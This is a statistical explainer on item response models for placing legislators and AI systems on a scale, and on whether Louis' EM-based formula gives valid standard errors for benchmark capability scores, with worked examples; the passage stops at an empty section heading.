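# Roll-call item response models for AI benchmarks, and whether Louis' method gives trustworthy standard errors for capability scores

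## How yes-or-no records place legislators and AI systems on a scale

An item response model is a statistical model that converts right-or-wrong or yes-or-no answers into positions on a scale. Psychologists developed these models for educational testing, to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Political scientists use the same mathematics to place legislators on a left-to-right scale based on their recorded votes, known as roll calls. AI researchers now use it to score AI systems on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions and tasks. In all three fields, the score is estimated from a limited number of answers, so it needs a standard error, a measure of how much it could vary by chance. One candidate for computing standard errors for AI scores is a formula that the statistician Thomas Louis published in 1982. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via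 Variational EM* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted this formula to roll calls.

### The response matrix

The data form a table of 0s and 1s called the response matrix. Each of its I rows represents a respondent (a legislator, a test-taker or an AI system), and each of its J columns represents an item (a roll call or a benchmark question). The entry y_ij is 1 if respondent i voted yea on item j, or answered it correctly, and 0 otherwise. Such tables can be large. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) uses 1,073 roll calls and 444,326 individual votes for the 106th US House of Representatives.

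The share of 1s in a legislator's row means little, because yea is the left-wing vote on some bills and the right-wing vote on others. An AI system's share of correct answers is more meaningful, but it misleads when systems have answered different items. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) encountered this problem with GPT 5.4 in *GIM*, Meta's 820-problem benchmark. At the highest reasoning setting, 2.3% of attempts failed, which pulled the average below that of the next setting down. An item response model can leave those cells blank and score the system on the rest. Scored this way, the highest setting ranked above the next one down.

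### From two policies to one curve

The roll-call version of the model starts from a theory of how legislators choose. Each legislator has a favourite policy, a point θ_i on a line, which political scientists call the ideal point. Roll call j offers two outcomes, a yea policy at ζ_j and a nay policy at ψ_j. The legislator's utility from an outcome falls with the square of its distance from the ideal point, and a random term covers everything else that might sway the vote:

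U(yea) = −(θ_i − ζ_j)² + η_ij

U(nay) = −(θ_i − ψ_j)² + ν_ij

The legislator votes yea when the yea utility is the larger. Subtracting one line from the other and multiplying out the squares gives

U(yea) − U(nay) = (ψ_j² − ζ_j²) + 2(ζ_j − ψ_j)θ_i + (η_ij − ν_ij).

The term θ_i² appears in both utilities and cancels, so what remains is a straight line in θ_i plus noise. Seo and colleagues let each random term follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with a scale s_j that sets how noisy the vote is. The difference between two independent Gumbel terms of the same scale follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of a yea then works out as

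p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α_j + β_j θ_i))),

with α_j = (ψ_j² − ζ_j²)/s_j and β_j = 2(ζ_j − ψ_j)/s_j.

This is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, which has one intercept α_j and one slope β_j for each item. Clinton and colleagues assume normal rather than logistic errors, which produces a probit curve of almost the same shape, and put a minus sign before the intercept. Neither choice matters much in practice.

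If a bill's yea policy lies at 1, its nay policy lies at 0, and s_j = 1, then α = −1 and β = 2. For a legislator at the yea policy, θ = 1, α + βθ is 1, so the probability of a yea vote is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. A legislator at 0 votes yea with probability 0.269, and one at 0.5 with probability 0.5. The position where the probability is 0.5 is always −α_j/β_j, and Clinton and Jackman (2009) point out in *To Simulate or NOMINATE?* that it equals (ζ_j + ψ_j)/2, the midpoint between the two policies.

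The votes determine the midpoint but not the two policies. A bill with its yea policy at 2, its nay policy at −1 and a noise scale of 3 also has α = −1 and β = 2, so it predicts exactly the same votes. The votes therefore can't distinguish a drastic proposal with a lot of noise from a mild one with little. Jackman (2001), in *Multidimensional Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, notes more generally that α_j and β_j do not determine the two positions without further assumptions.

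### The same curve as a test

The same formula applies when the respondent is an AI system, 1 means a right answer, and θ_i is ability (or, for systems, a capability score). Clinton and colleagues state that the spatial voting model is equivalent to the two-parameter model of educational testing. The even point −α_j/β_j becomes the item's difficulty, the ability at which a system succeeds half the time, and the slope β_j becomes the item's discrimination. With a slope of 2, a system half a unit below the difficulty has a 27% chance of success, and a system half a unit above has a 73% chance. With a slope of 0.5, the chances are 44% and 56%, so the item does little to tell the two systems apart.

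For legislators, the logistic curve follows from a stylised theory of choice in which they tend to vote for whichever policy, yea or nay, is closer to their preferred point. A benchmark question has no such policies, and an AI system does not choose whether to be right or wrong in this way, so for AI systems the curve is an assumption about how success rises with ability.

The sign of the slope β_j also means different things in the two settings. In a legislature, it is positive when the yea policy lies to the right of the nay policy and negative when it lies to the left, and both kinds of bill are common. On a benchmark, a negative slope would mean that more capable systems do worse, which is usually a reason to check the answer key. Analysts of AI data therefore often allow only positive slopes, as Patel and colleagues do. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center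 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems, uses a more restrictive one-parameter model, in which every item has the same slope and only difficulty varies. CAISI chose this model for its simplicity and good predictions.

### Local independence and the likelihood

Fitting the curve to a whole table requires the joint probability of all its cells, and calculating that requires an assumption about how the cells relate. The usual assumption is local independence, which means that the answers are independent of one another once ability and the item parameters are known.

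The columns can still be correlated. Suppose half the systems have ability 1 and half have ability 0, and all of them answer two questions like the bill above, with α = −1 and β = 2. Systems with ability 1 get each question right 73.1% of the time, and those with ability 0 get it right 26.9% of the time. Each question therefore has a success rate of 50%, so if the two were unrelated, a quarter of the systems would get both right. Instead, 30% do, because success on one question is a sign of ability, and ability helps with the other. Within each half, success on one question is unrelated to success on the other. Local independence means that ability accounts for all of the correlation in the table.

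Under that assumption the probabilities multiply. The likelihood of the table, meaning the probability of the observed answers for given parameter values, is a product over cells:

L = ∏_i ∏_j p_ij^(y_ij) (1 − p_ij)^(1 − y_ij).

The likelihood is the product of one factor for each filled cell, which is p_ij if the cell holds a 1 and 1 − p_ij if it holds a 0. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the values of θ, α and β that make this product as large as possible. For the 105th US Senate, with 100 senators and 534 roll calls that were not unanimous, Clinton and colleagues count 1,168 unknowns.

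The political scientists Poole and Rosenthal (1983) adopted the assumption "for tractability" in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, though they expected it to fail in some cases. One was a series of amendments on the federal funding of abortion, where whatever sways a vote on one amendment probably sways the vote on the next. Another was the two Democratic senators from Georgia, who were likely to share the same local pressures. The same doubt applies to benchmarks, since SWE-Bench Verified, one of the tests that CAISI uses, draws its 489 software problems from only 12 code repositories.

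### Fixing the scale

Even a perfect table of yes-or-no records cannot determine where zero is on the scale. Adding 5 to every θ_i and subtracting 5β_j from every α_j leaves each α_j + β_j θ_i unchanged, so every probability stays the same. The unit of measurement is also arbitrary, because doubling every ability θ_i and halving every slope β_j changes no probability. Multiplying both by −1 also preserves the probabilities but reverses the scale, swapping left with right or able with unable. Researchers therefore have to set the location, scale and direction by convention, which statisticians call an identification constraint.

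Clinton and colleagues offer two ways to fix the scale for legislators. An analyst can place two legislators at arbitrary points, such as the liberal senator Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1, or require all the ideal points to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second method doesn't determine the scale's direction, so Jackman chooses the version with Democrats on the left.

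The Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely cited AI score from the research group Epoch AI, uses both steps. It fits the same logistic curve to each system's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to single items. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI first makes the benchmark difficulties sum to zero and the slopes, all positive, have a geometric mean of 1. It then rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two systems have no error bars because they define the scale, and every other system's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that an index value means nothing on its own. The same is true of a standard error, because multiplying the scale by ten also multiplies the standard error by ten without changing how much is known about the system.

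### Item information and the standard error

A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate over many repetitions of the data. For roll calls, Clinton and colleagues describe the repetitions as hypothetical votes by the same legislators on the same bills, with new random terms each time. Clinton and Jackman later doubted that this makes sense for a legislature, whose votes are not a random sample from any population they could name. A benchmark run is easier to repeat, but a second run on the same questions captures only the randomness in a system's answers. The chance variation in a 2PL model can also include chance differences in how well questions of equal difficulty and discrimination suit the system.

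The calculation is short when the item parameters are known. The log-likelihood of one respondent's row is the sum over items of y_j(α_j + β_j θ) − log(1 + exp(α_j + β_j θ)). Its slope in θ is

Σ_j β_j (y_j − p_j),

and the estimate of ability is the value at which this equals zero. A right answer to an item with a steep curve therefore counts for more than one to an item with a flat curve. Differentiating once more gives the curvature, which with the sign reversed is

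Σ_j β_j² p_j (1 − p_j).

Each term in this sum is the information from one item. A sharply curved likelihood falls quickly on either side of its peak, so only a narrow range of θ values fits the answers well. The standard error is one over the square root of the sum.

An item with α = −1 and β = 2 has a difficulty of 0.5. A system of ability 1 answers it correctly with probability 0.731, so the item's information is 4 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.786. Four hundred such items have a total information of about 315, and the standard error of the system's estimated ability is 1/√315, or about 0.056. The system would get about 292 of the 400 right on average, with a standard deviation of about nine. Nine more correct answers by chance would raise its estimated ability from 1.00 to about 1.06.

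The same 400 items measure other systems less well, or slightly better:

| Ability θ | Chance of success | Information per item | Standard error from 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.181 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.027 | 0.307 |

When a system answers nearly every item correctly, evaluators learn almost nothing about its ability from most of the test. This happens to old benchmarks as systems improve. Adding more items of the same difficulty helps only slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

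The figure of 0.056 depends on knowing α and β exactly. In practice, analysts estimate them from the same table, and errors in those estimates affect the ability scores. For years, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal computed standard errors for legislators with the bill parameters held fixed at their estimates. By Clinton and colleagues' account, Poole and Rosenthal themselves called this invalid, but it saved an enormous amount of computing. Patel and colleagues use a similar formula for GIM that takes the calibrated item parameters as given. It yields 95% intervals of about ±0.05 for most systems, and they advise readers to give little weight to gaps below about 0.1. Louis' method is one way to include the uncertainty that comes from not observing the item parameters directly.

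### From Congress to benchmarks

Poole and Rosenthal's 1983 paper introduced NOMINATE, the program that made this kind of scaling standard practice in the study of Congress, and tested it on US Senate votes from 1979 to 1981. They published the paper in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 1985. NOMINATE gives legislators a bell-shaped utility function instead of the quadratic one, so it is closely related to the 2PL model but not identical to it. The two utility functions are nearly the same near the ideal point, and Clinton and Jackman report that the estimates usually are too, with differences mostly at the extremes.

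Jackman's 2001 paper explicitly treated roll calls as item responses. In the 105th Senate, he found that 446 of 486 votes had slopes distinguishable from zero on a single left–right dimension. Clinton and colleagues set out the general method in 2004, and their one-dimensional model correctly classified 89.9% of individual votes in the 106th House. Scholars of Congress and people who compile AI leaderboards want to know about the respondents, whereas educational testers mostly want to know about the questions, so that they can equate one year's exam with the next.

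According to Patel and colleagues, researchers first used item response models to evaluate language systems in 2016. Much of the later interest came from a desire to reduce the cost of evaluation. By 2024, researchers had shown that 100 well-chosen items could reproduce the rankings from a benchmark of 14,000 items.

In a large recent application to safety, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models to 5,255 items across eight benchmarks. They coded a response as 1 if the benchmark rewards it, such as refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one that looks harmful. After dropping items that no model answered or that produced the same result for every model, they fitted a separate 2PL model to each benchmark. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold across the items within each benchmark, and statistical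 tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. This is some evidence against the one-parameter shortcut, at least for safety items.

They then found that the eight scores do not reflect a single underlying quality. One factor accounts for 47% of the variation between systems, and three account for 77%. The three factors are strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of requests that are harmful only in context. Systems that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on answering harmless ones, and a single "safety ability" would hide that trade-off.

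Having few respondents and many items also caused problems. Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, but here fewer than 200 respondents faced thousands of items. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the systems into halves and fitted the model to each half separately, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half of the AdvBench data kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding prior distributions that discourage extreme values raised the figure to 68%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing.

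### What an error bar decides

Capability scores now support public claims about companies and countries. In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese system DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier. On CAISI's scale, 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 749 ± 46, both at 95% confidence. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 51 ± 54 points, which is too uncertain to show which system is better, and CAISI reasonably called them similar. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 1260 ± 28, is clearly ahead of both. But the error bars are themselves estimates that depend on the statistical model, and if the true uncertainty were half as large, DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.4 mini would be clear.

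The uncertainty in a score also depends on how much testing the system has had. When the British and American institutes assessed the Chinese system Kimi K3 in July 2026, they based its cyber score on one benchmark of 41 tasks, while other systems had results from several benchmarks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives this as the reason for Kimi K3's wider interval.

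The gaps between models at the top of a leaderboard are often smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, at 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. Claude Fable 5 took the record in June with 162.5, well inside that interval. Epoch AI has since rebuilt the index on a Bayesian model, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one of the reasons.

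## How Louis' method recovers a standard error when part of the data is unseen

The standard errors for the 400-item test assume that the item parameters are known. When they are unseen, one option is to average the likelihood over their possible values. For the 2PL model, this average is an integral with no closed form, so its peak is hard to find and the curvature there is even harder to measure. The EM algorithm can find the peak, and Louis' method then calculates the curvature at that point.

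### The EM algorithm

EM stands for expectation–maximisation. Let y be the observed data, z the unseen data and φ the parameter. The expectation step starts from a guess φ₀ and works out how probable each value of z is, given y and φ₀. It then averages the log-likelihood of the complete data, y and z together, weighting each value of z by its probability. This gives a function of φ, usually written Q(φ | φ₀). The maximisation step finds the φ that makes Q largest, which becomes the next guess. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977), in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, named the procedure and proved that the likelihood of the observed data never falls from one round to the next.

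These steps don't produce a standard error. Each round only maximizes Q, so the algorithm can reach the maximum of the observed-data likelihood without computing its curvature there. The curvature of Q is easy to compute at the end, but Friedl and Kauermann (2013), in *Information Principles in Random Effects Models*, warn against taking standard errors from it because it doesn't account for the information lost because z is unseen. Holmes (2016), in *Notes on computing the Fisher Information matrix for MARSS models*, attributes the error to the averages inside Q. These averages depend on the parameter, but Q holds them fixed at the last estimate, which ignores their uncertainty.

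### The missing-information principle and Louis' identity

In 1972 Orchard and Woodbury stated the missing-information principle, which gives the size of the correction:

observed information = complete-data information − missing information.

It follows from the rule for conditional probability, log f(y) = log f(y, z) − log f(z | y), where f is a probability density that depends on φ. Differentiating twice, reversing the signs and averaging over z gives the three terms. The missing information is the average curvature of log f(z | y), so computing it directly means differentiating the conditional density of the unseen data, which is often the difficult part. In 1982 Louis showed how to get the missing information from the complete-data likelihood instead.

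The derivation uses the gradient of the log-likelihood, meaning its slope in φ. Statisticians call this the score, which is confusing here because it has nothing to do with a capability score. With a prime for the derivative in φ, the complete-data gradient is G_c = f′(y, z)/f(y, z) and the observed-data gradient is G = f′(y)/f(y). Since f(y) is the integral of f(y, z) over z, and ordinary models allow the derivative to move inside the integral,

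G = ∫ f′(y, z) dz / f(y)

= ∫ [f′(y, z)/f(y, z)] × [f(y, z)/f(y)] dz

= E[G_c | y].

The middle line multiplies and divides by f(y, z). Its right-hand bracket is the conditional density of z given y, so the integral is an average of G_c over the possible values of z. The observed gradient is therefore the conditional mean of the complete-data gradient, a result called Fisher's identity. The identity also explains why EM works. When EM converges, the average complete-data gradient is zero, so the observed gradient is zero too.

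Curvature needs one more derivative. The quotient rule, with the sign reversed, gives the complete-data information and the observed information:

I_com = G_c² − f″(y, z)/f(y, z)

I_obs = G² − f″(y)/f(y).

Multiplying and dividing by f(y, z) again turns the last fraction into a conditional mean:

f″(y)/f(y) = E[f″(y, z)/f(y, z) | y] = E[G_c² | y] − E[I_com | y].

Substituting this into the line for I_obs gives

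I_obs = E[I_com | y] − (E[G_c² | y] − G²).

By Fisher's identity G is the conditional mean of G_c, so the bracket is a mean square minus a squared mean, which is a variance:

**I_obs = E[I_com | y] − Var(G_c | y).**

This is Louis' identity. Every term on the right comes from the complete-data likelihood, averaged over the conditional distribution of z. With several parameters, the two information terms become matrices and the variance becomes a covariance matrix.

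The variance measures how far the unseen data could have moved the estimate. If every plausible value of z gives the same gradient, seeing z would have changed nothing, so no information is lost. The loss is large when some values of z pull φ up and others pull it down. Because a variance is never negative, leaving it out can make the standard error too small but never too large.

### An example from genetics

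Dempster and colleagues illustrate EM with 197 animals in four categories, with counts of 125, 18, 20 and 34. A genetic model gives the categories probabilities 1/2 + φ/4, (1 − φ)/4, (1 − φ)/4 and φ/4. The sum in the first category is a nuisance, so they imagine that it consists of two hidden categories with probabilities 1/2 and φ/4. The unseen quantity z is how many of the 125 animals belong to the φ/4 part. If z were known, the log-likelihood would be, apart from a constant,

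(z + 34) log φ + 38 log(1 − φ),

and the estimate of φ would simply be (z + 34)/(z + 72).

Each of the 125 animals belongs to the φ/4 part with probability φ/(2 + φ). At the starting value φ = 0.5, that probability is 0.2, so the expected z is 25 and the next estimate is 59/97, or 0.608. The next round gives 0.624, and the estimates converge to 0.6268.

At that value the probability is 0.2386 and the expected z is 29.83. The complete-data gradient is (z + 34)/φ − 38/(1 − φ), and differentiating again gives the average complete-data information:

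63.83/φ² + 38/(1 − φ)² = 162.45 + 272.87 = 435.3.

Only z is random in the gradient, so the variance of the gradient is the variance of z divided by φ². The split of the 125 animals follows a binomial distribution, with variance 125 × 0.2386 × 0.7614 = 22.71. The missing information is therefore 22.71/0.3929 = 57.8, and

I_obs = 435.3 − 57.8 = 377.5.

The standard error is 1/√377.5, or 0.0515. Without subtracting the missing information, it would be 1/√435.3, or 0.0479, which is about 7% too small. In this example the observed log-likelihood is simple enough to differentiate twice by hand, which gives an information of 125/(2 + φ)² + 38/(1 − φ)² + 34/φ², also equal to 377.5.

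When a model has several parameters, losing information about one can raise the standard error of another. Slud (2019), in *R Computations with T. Louis EM-Information Formula*, uses a table of six cells in which two are merged. Louis' method subtracts the binomial variance of the split between those two cells from the information matrix's entries for two of the three parameters, and leaves the third parameter's entries unchanged. The third parameter's standard error still rises, because standard errors come from inverting the whole matrix and the third parameter shares a nonzero entry with one of the others.

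### Other routes to the same matrix

In the genetic example, the missing share of the information is 57.8/435.3 = 0.1328, and each late round of EM leaves the same fraction of the previous round's error. In Dempster and colleagues' iterations, this fraction is almost constant from the third round on. Supplemented EM, which Meng and Rubin introduced in 1991, uses it to calculate the information in the observed data as 435.3 × (1 − 0.1328) = 377.5. With many parameters, the fraction becomes a matrix, which the analyst estimates by moving one parameter at a time away from its final value and running EM again. This needs little new code, but it takes many extra rounds, and the estimated matrix entries are ratios of very small differences that can be slow to stabilize.

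Oakes (1999), in *Direct calculation of the information matrix via the EM*, found a formula that uses only Q:

I_obs = −(∂²Q/∂φ² + ∂²Q/∂φ₀∂φ), evaluated at φ₀ = φ.

The first term is the negative of the complete-data information. The mixed derivative measures how Q's gradient changes when the guess used to compute the averages changes, which is the dependence that Holmes says the curvature of Q ignores. In the genetic example, the expected z is 125φ₀/(2 + φ₀), whose derivative is 250/(2 + φ₀)² = 36.23. Dividing by φ gives 57.8 again, without computing a variance. This approach requires differentiating the expectation step. Chalmers (2018), in *Numerical approximation of the observed information matrix with Oakes' identity*, replaces that derivative with a numerical approximation and tests it on an item response model.

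An analyst can also skip the identities and differentiate numerically. Jamshidian and Jennrich (2000), in *Standard Errors for EM Estimation*, consider differentiating either the observed gradient or the map from one EM guess to the next. Both versions take more computation as the number of parameters grows. Their results also depend on the step size, because too large a step approximates the curvature poorly and too small a step magnifies rounding error.

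These methods all compute the same matrix, so their results should agree if the arithmetic is correct. Larsson (2026), in *A Deeper Look into the EM Algorithm*, checks this on counts of dark, mottled and light peppered moths whose genotypes are unseen. Differentiating the gradient, subtracting missing from complete information and differentiating the EM map all give the same matrix to within a tiny tolerance. Accounting for the unseen genotypes lowers the information from 19,242 to 18,488 for one gene frequency and from 8,271 to 6,817 for another.

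How hard Louis' formula is to compute depends on how the unseen quantities relate to one another, so statisticians' differing judgements of it are compatible. Bartolucci, Farcomeni and Pennoni (2012), in *A note on the application of the Oakes' identity*, call its correction term hard to compute in general and prefer Oakes' formula for their own models. Holmes judges it unworkable for a class of time-series models, because the unseen state at each time is correlated with the state at every other time, and T time steps produce about T²/2 covariances. Item response models are an easier case, and Liu and Chalmers (2021), in *A note on computing Louis' observed information matrix identity*, recommend the formula as a standard method for them.

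### Unseen items in the 2PL model

In educational testing, the unseen quantities are usually the test-takers' abilities and the parameters are the items' intercepts and slopes, so Louis' method produces standard errors for the items. Seo and colleagues swap these roles, which suits anyone interested in the respondents. They treat each θ_i as a fixed unknown number and each pair (α_j, β_j) as a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. For AI benchmarks, y is then the response matrix, z is the set of item parameters, and φ includes the capability scores.

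With known items, the gradient for system i is Σ_j β_j(y_ij − p_ij) and its information is Σ_j β_j² p_ij(1 − p_ij). Louis' identity replaces the information with its average over the plausible item parameters and subtracts the variance of the gradient. Given the answers and the abilities, the items are independent of one another, so the variance is a sum over items with no cross-terms between them:

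information on system i = Σ_j { E[β_j² p_ij(1 − p_ij) | y] − Var(β_j(y_ij − p_ij) | y) }.

The subtracted variance is the information lost because the item parameters are unknown. A wrong answer to a question of unknown difficulty could mean that the question is hard or that the system is weak.

Not knowing the items also ties the systems' scores together. With known items, the information matrix has zeros everywhere off the diagonal, since one system's answers carry no information about another's ability. With unseen items, the entry for systems i and k is

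−Σ_j Cov(β_j(y_ij − p_ij), β_j(y_kj − p_kj) | y).

Both gradients depend on the same α_j and β_j, so an error about an item affects both systems.

As a rough example, suppose that four systems answer 100 items, every slope is known to be 2, the unseen intercepts have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and all success probabilities are near one half. If the intercepts were known, each system's capability score would have an information of 100 × 4 × 0.25 = 100 and a standard error of 0.100. The four systems' answers reduce the variance of each intercept from 0.25 to about 0.2. This remaining uncertainty gives each system's gradient a variance of about (2 × 0.25)² × 0.2 = 0.05 per item, or 5 for the whole test. The observed information matrix therefore has 95 on the diagonal and −5 everywhere else. Inverting it gives a variance of 0.010625 for each system and a covariance of 0.000625 between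 any two, so each standard error rises to 0.103.

The shared part of the error arises because these 100 items may be easier or harder than the population they came from. If they are easier, all four systems look more able by the same amount. Adding items reduces this error, but adding systems does not, because they all face the same items. The shared error cancels in the gap between two systems. The standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.010625 − 2 × 0.000625) = 0.141, the same as with known items, whereas treating the two errors as independent would give 0.146. A leaderboard that publishes only one error bar per system omits the covariance readers need to compare systems. With unknown slopes, the gaps also become less certain, because an item's slope determines how much an answer counts.

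In the full version, the spread of the item parameters is also unknown. Seo and colleagues estimate three numbers for it: the variance of the intercepts, the variance of the slopes and their covariance. Let A be the block of the information matrix for the abilities, C the block for these three numbers, and B the block that connects them. The variances of the ability estimates are then the diagonal entries of

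(A − B C⁻¹ Bᵀ)⁻¹,

where the subtraction accounts for having estimated the spread from the same table.

When the analyst estimates all three numbers freely, shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the likelihood, so the exact information matrix has no inverse until a constraint rules out both. Seo and colleagues standardise their estimates before comparing them with the true values in simulations.

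### The conditions for a valid standard error

Louis' identity is algebraic, so it gives the curvature of whatever likelihood the analyst writes down, even if the model is wrong. Treating the inverse of that curvature as a variance is justified when the model is correct, because the average curvature then equals the variance of the observed gradient over repeated data sets, and the variance formula reduces to one over the information. This equality can fail if the curves have the wrong shape or the answers depend on one another in ways the model leaves out. When it fails, Louis' method still computes the curvature correctly but gives the wrong standard error. Sandwich standard errors address part of this problem by also estimating the gradient's variance from the data.

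The estimate must also be at a peak of the likelihood, away from the edge of the range of possible values. Bartolucci and colleagues used five yearly surveys of marijuana use among 237 teenagers to fit a model in which each person moves between unseen states. They obtained standard errors with two states, but when they used three, one of the probabilities of moving between states fell to zero and the information matrix could not be inverted. An equivalent problem arises on a benchmark when a system answers every item correctly. If all slopes are positive, the likelihood keeps rising as the system's ability increases, so there is no peak at which to measure curvature. EM can also stop at a flat point that is not the highest peak, so analysts run it from several starting values.

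Even at a proper peak, an interval of ±1.96 standard errors relies on the estimate being roughly normally distributed, which takes enough data. For the two-state model, Bartolucci and colleagues compared their standard errors with those from a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model, refits the model each time and measures the spread of the estimates. They describe the two sets as always very close. For the probability of starting in the first state, the standard error is 0.0178 from the information matrix and 0.0166 from 1,000 bootstrap samples. But for a response probability estimated at 0.955, near its limit of 1, the figures are 0.0137 and 0.0096, so the first is more than 40% larger. In the 2PL model with unseen items, the relevant amount of data is the number of items, because adding items leaves the number of abilities unchanged. The normal approximation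 is therefore much safer for a benchmark of thousands of questions than for the 41 cyber tasks behind Kimi K3's score.

Louis' identity requires averages and variances from the exact conditional distribution of the unseen data. In the genetic example, that distribution is binomial, so they can be calculated exactly. For the 2PL model, the distribution of an item's intercept and slope given the answers has no closed form. Friedl and Kauermann handle a similar problem with numerical integration, which replaces the integral with a weighted sum over a grid of points. Seo and colleagues use a variational approximation, which replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one. If the approximation is too narrow, the gradient's variance is too small, and the method subtracts too little information. In the genetic example, halving the variance would lower the standard error from 0.0515 to 0.0496,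 and the mistake would not be visible in the output.

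## The case for Louis standard errors on benchmark data

Seo and colleagues built their method for Congress and tested it only on simulated and congressional votes. Applying it to AI benchmarks is an inference from two similarities. Both kinds of data fit the same statistical model, and most benchmark tables, like a legislature's voting records, have few respondents and many items. With few respondents, the item parameters remain uncertain, and Louis' method includes that uncertainty through one calculation after the fit. A bootstrap has to refit the model many times to do the same. In Seo and colleagues' tests, the two methods gave closely matching standard errors.

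### Fixed respondents and random items

Because the abilities are treated as fixed unknown numbers, the analyst doesn't have to assume they follow a particular distribution. This suits leaderboards, which are not samples from a population. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, notes that a row in an agent benchmark is usually a language model plus a scaffold, the program that gives it tools and manages its steps. Several rows can share one language model, so it would be a poor fit to treat their abilities as independent draws from a bell curve.

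*Fast Estimation of Ideal Points with Massive Data* (Imai, Lo and Olmsted, 2016) instead gives both legislators and bills normal prior distributions, which pull extreme estimates towards the middle. A system with an estimated ability of 3 and a standard error of 0.307, as in the 400-item test, would drop to about 2.74 under a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The pull is strongest for the systems whose abilities are estimated least precisely, which on an old benchmark are the frontier systems.

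Seo and colleagues draw the items from a normal distribution, which has a natural interpretation for a benchmark. Five hundred programming problems represent many others that the benchmark's makers could have chosen, and the standard error should include the uncertainty from that choice. Clinton and Jackman object that roll calls are not a random sample, and the same is true of most benchmark questions. But evaluators can at least collect new questions of the same kind, as the makers of LiveCodeBench do when they add problems from recent programming contests.

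There is also a statistical reason to average over the items. If every item has its own fixed intercept and slope, each new item adds two unknowns and only I answers to estimate them from. Adding items therefore never makes the item parameter estimates more precise, and their errors can bias the ability estimates however long the test is. Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem.

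When two systems answer many questions that all have a slope of 1, estimating a separate intercept for each question along with the abilities makes the estimated gap between the systems about twice the true one. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, do not help to separate them. On a question that only one gets right, the best-fitting intercept puts the difficulty halfway between the two abilities. If the fitted gap is g, the likelihood of such a question is σ(g/2)² if the stronger system got it right and σ(−g/2)² if the weaker one did, where σ is the logistic function. The likelihood is highest when σ(g/2) equals the share of these questions that the stronger system got right. As questions are added, this share approaches σ of the true gap, so the fitted gap approaches twice the true gap, or 2 if the true gap is 1.

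With I systems, the gap is too large by a factor of roughly I/(I − 1), or about 8% for 14 systems and 1.4% for 72. The problem is therefore mild on a large leaderboard, although unknown slopes add further errors. Political scientists encountered this incidental parameters problem in small chambers. In *Small chamber ideal point estimation*, Peress (2009) developed an estimator that avoids the problem, found that it improved on conventional estimators in simulated small chambers, and applied it to US Supreme Court justices.

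Averaging over the items replaces their 2J unknowns with the three numbers that describe their spread. The number of unknowns then stays at I + 3 as J grows, so ordinary likelihood theory applies. This requires the assumed distribution of items to be about right.

Educational testers average over the test-takers instead, because a school exam has far more of them than questions. The choice depends on the relative numbers of people and items, not on the field. One of the political data sets that Imai and colleagues list has 2.8 million voters and 12 referendum votes, so averaging over the voters would make more sense there.

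### The Pólya–Gamma identity

The average over items has no closed form because a product of logistic curves does not combine neatly with a normal distribution. In 2013 Polson, Scott and Windle published an identity that gets around this by writing the logistic curve as a mixture of bell-shaped ones. For one cell of the table, with x = α_j + β_j θ_i, the probability of the observed answer y is

e^(xy) / (1 + e^x) = ½ e^((y − ½)x) ∫ e^(−wx²/2) f(w) dw.

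The integral runs over positive values of w, and f is the density of a Pólya–Gamma distribution, PG(1, 0). A PG(b, c) variable is an infinite weighted sum of independent gamma variables g_k, each with shape b:

(1/2π²) Σ_k g_k / ((k − ½)² + c²/4π²).

Fitting the model requires only the mean, so the analyst never has to compute this sum. For PG(1, c), the mean is tanh(c/2)/(2c). It is ¼ when c is 0 and falls as c moves away from 0.

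The integral equals 1/cosh(x/2), so the identity is easy to check. For a right answer with x = 1, the right-hand side is ½ × 1.649/1.128 = 0.731, which is also the probability from the logistic curve.

Once w is known, the exponent is (y − ½)x − wx²/2, which is quadratic in x. The answer therefore acts like a measurement of x with value (y − ½)/w and normal error of variance 1/w. With w = ¼, a right answer acts like a measurement of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so a single answer gives very little information about x. Seo and colleagues add one such unseen weight, w_ij, for every cell, or about 575,000 weights for a House of 395 members and 1,455 votes.

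Averaging over the weights recovers the original likelihood exactly, so Louis' method can treat the weights as additional missing data and still target the correct curvature. An earlier variational method replaced the logistic curve with a lower bound that has a different curvature.

### Fitting the abilities

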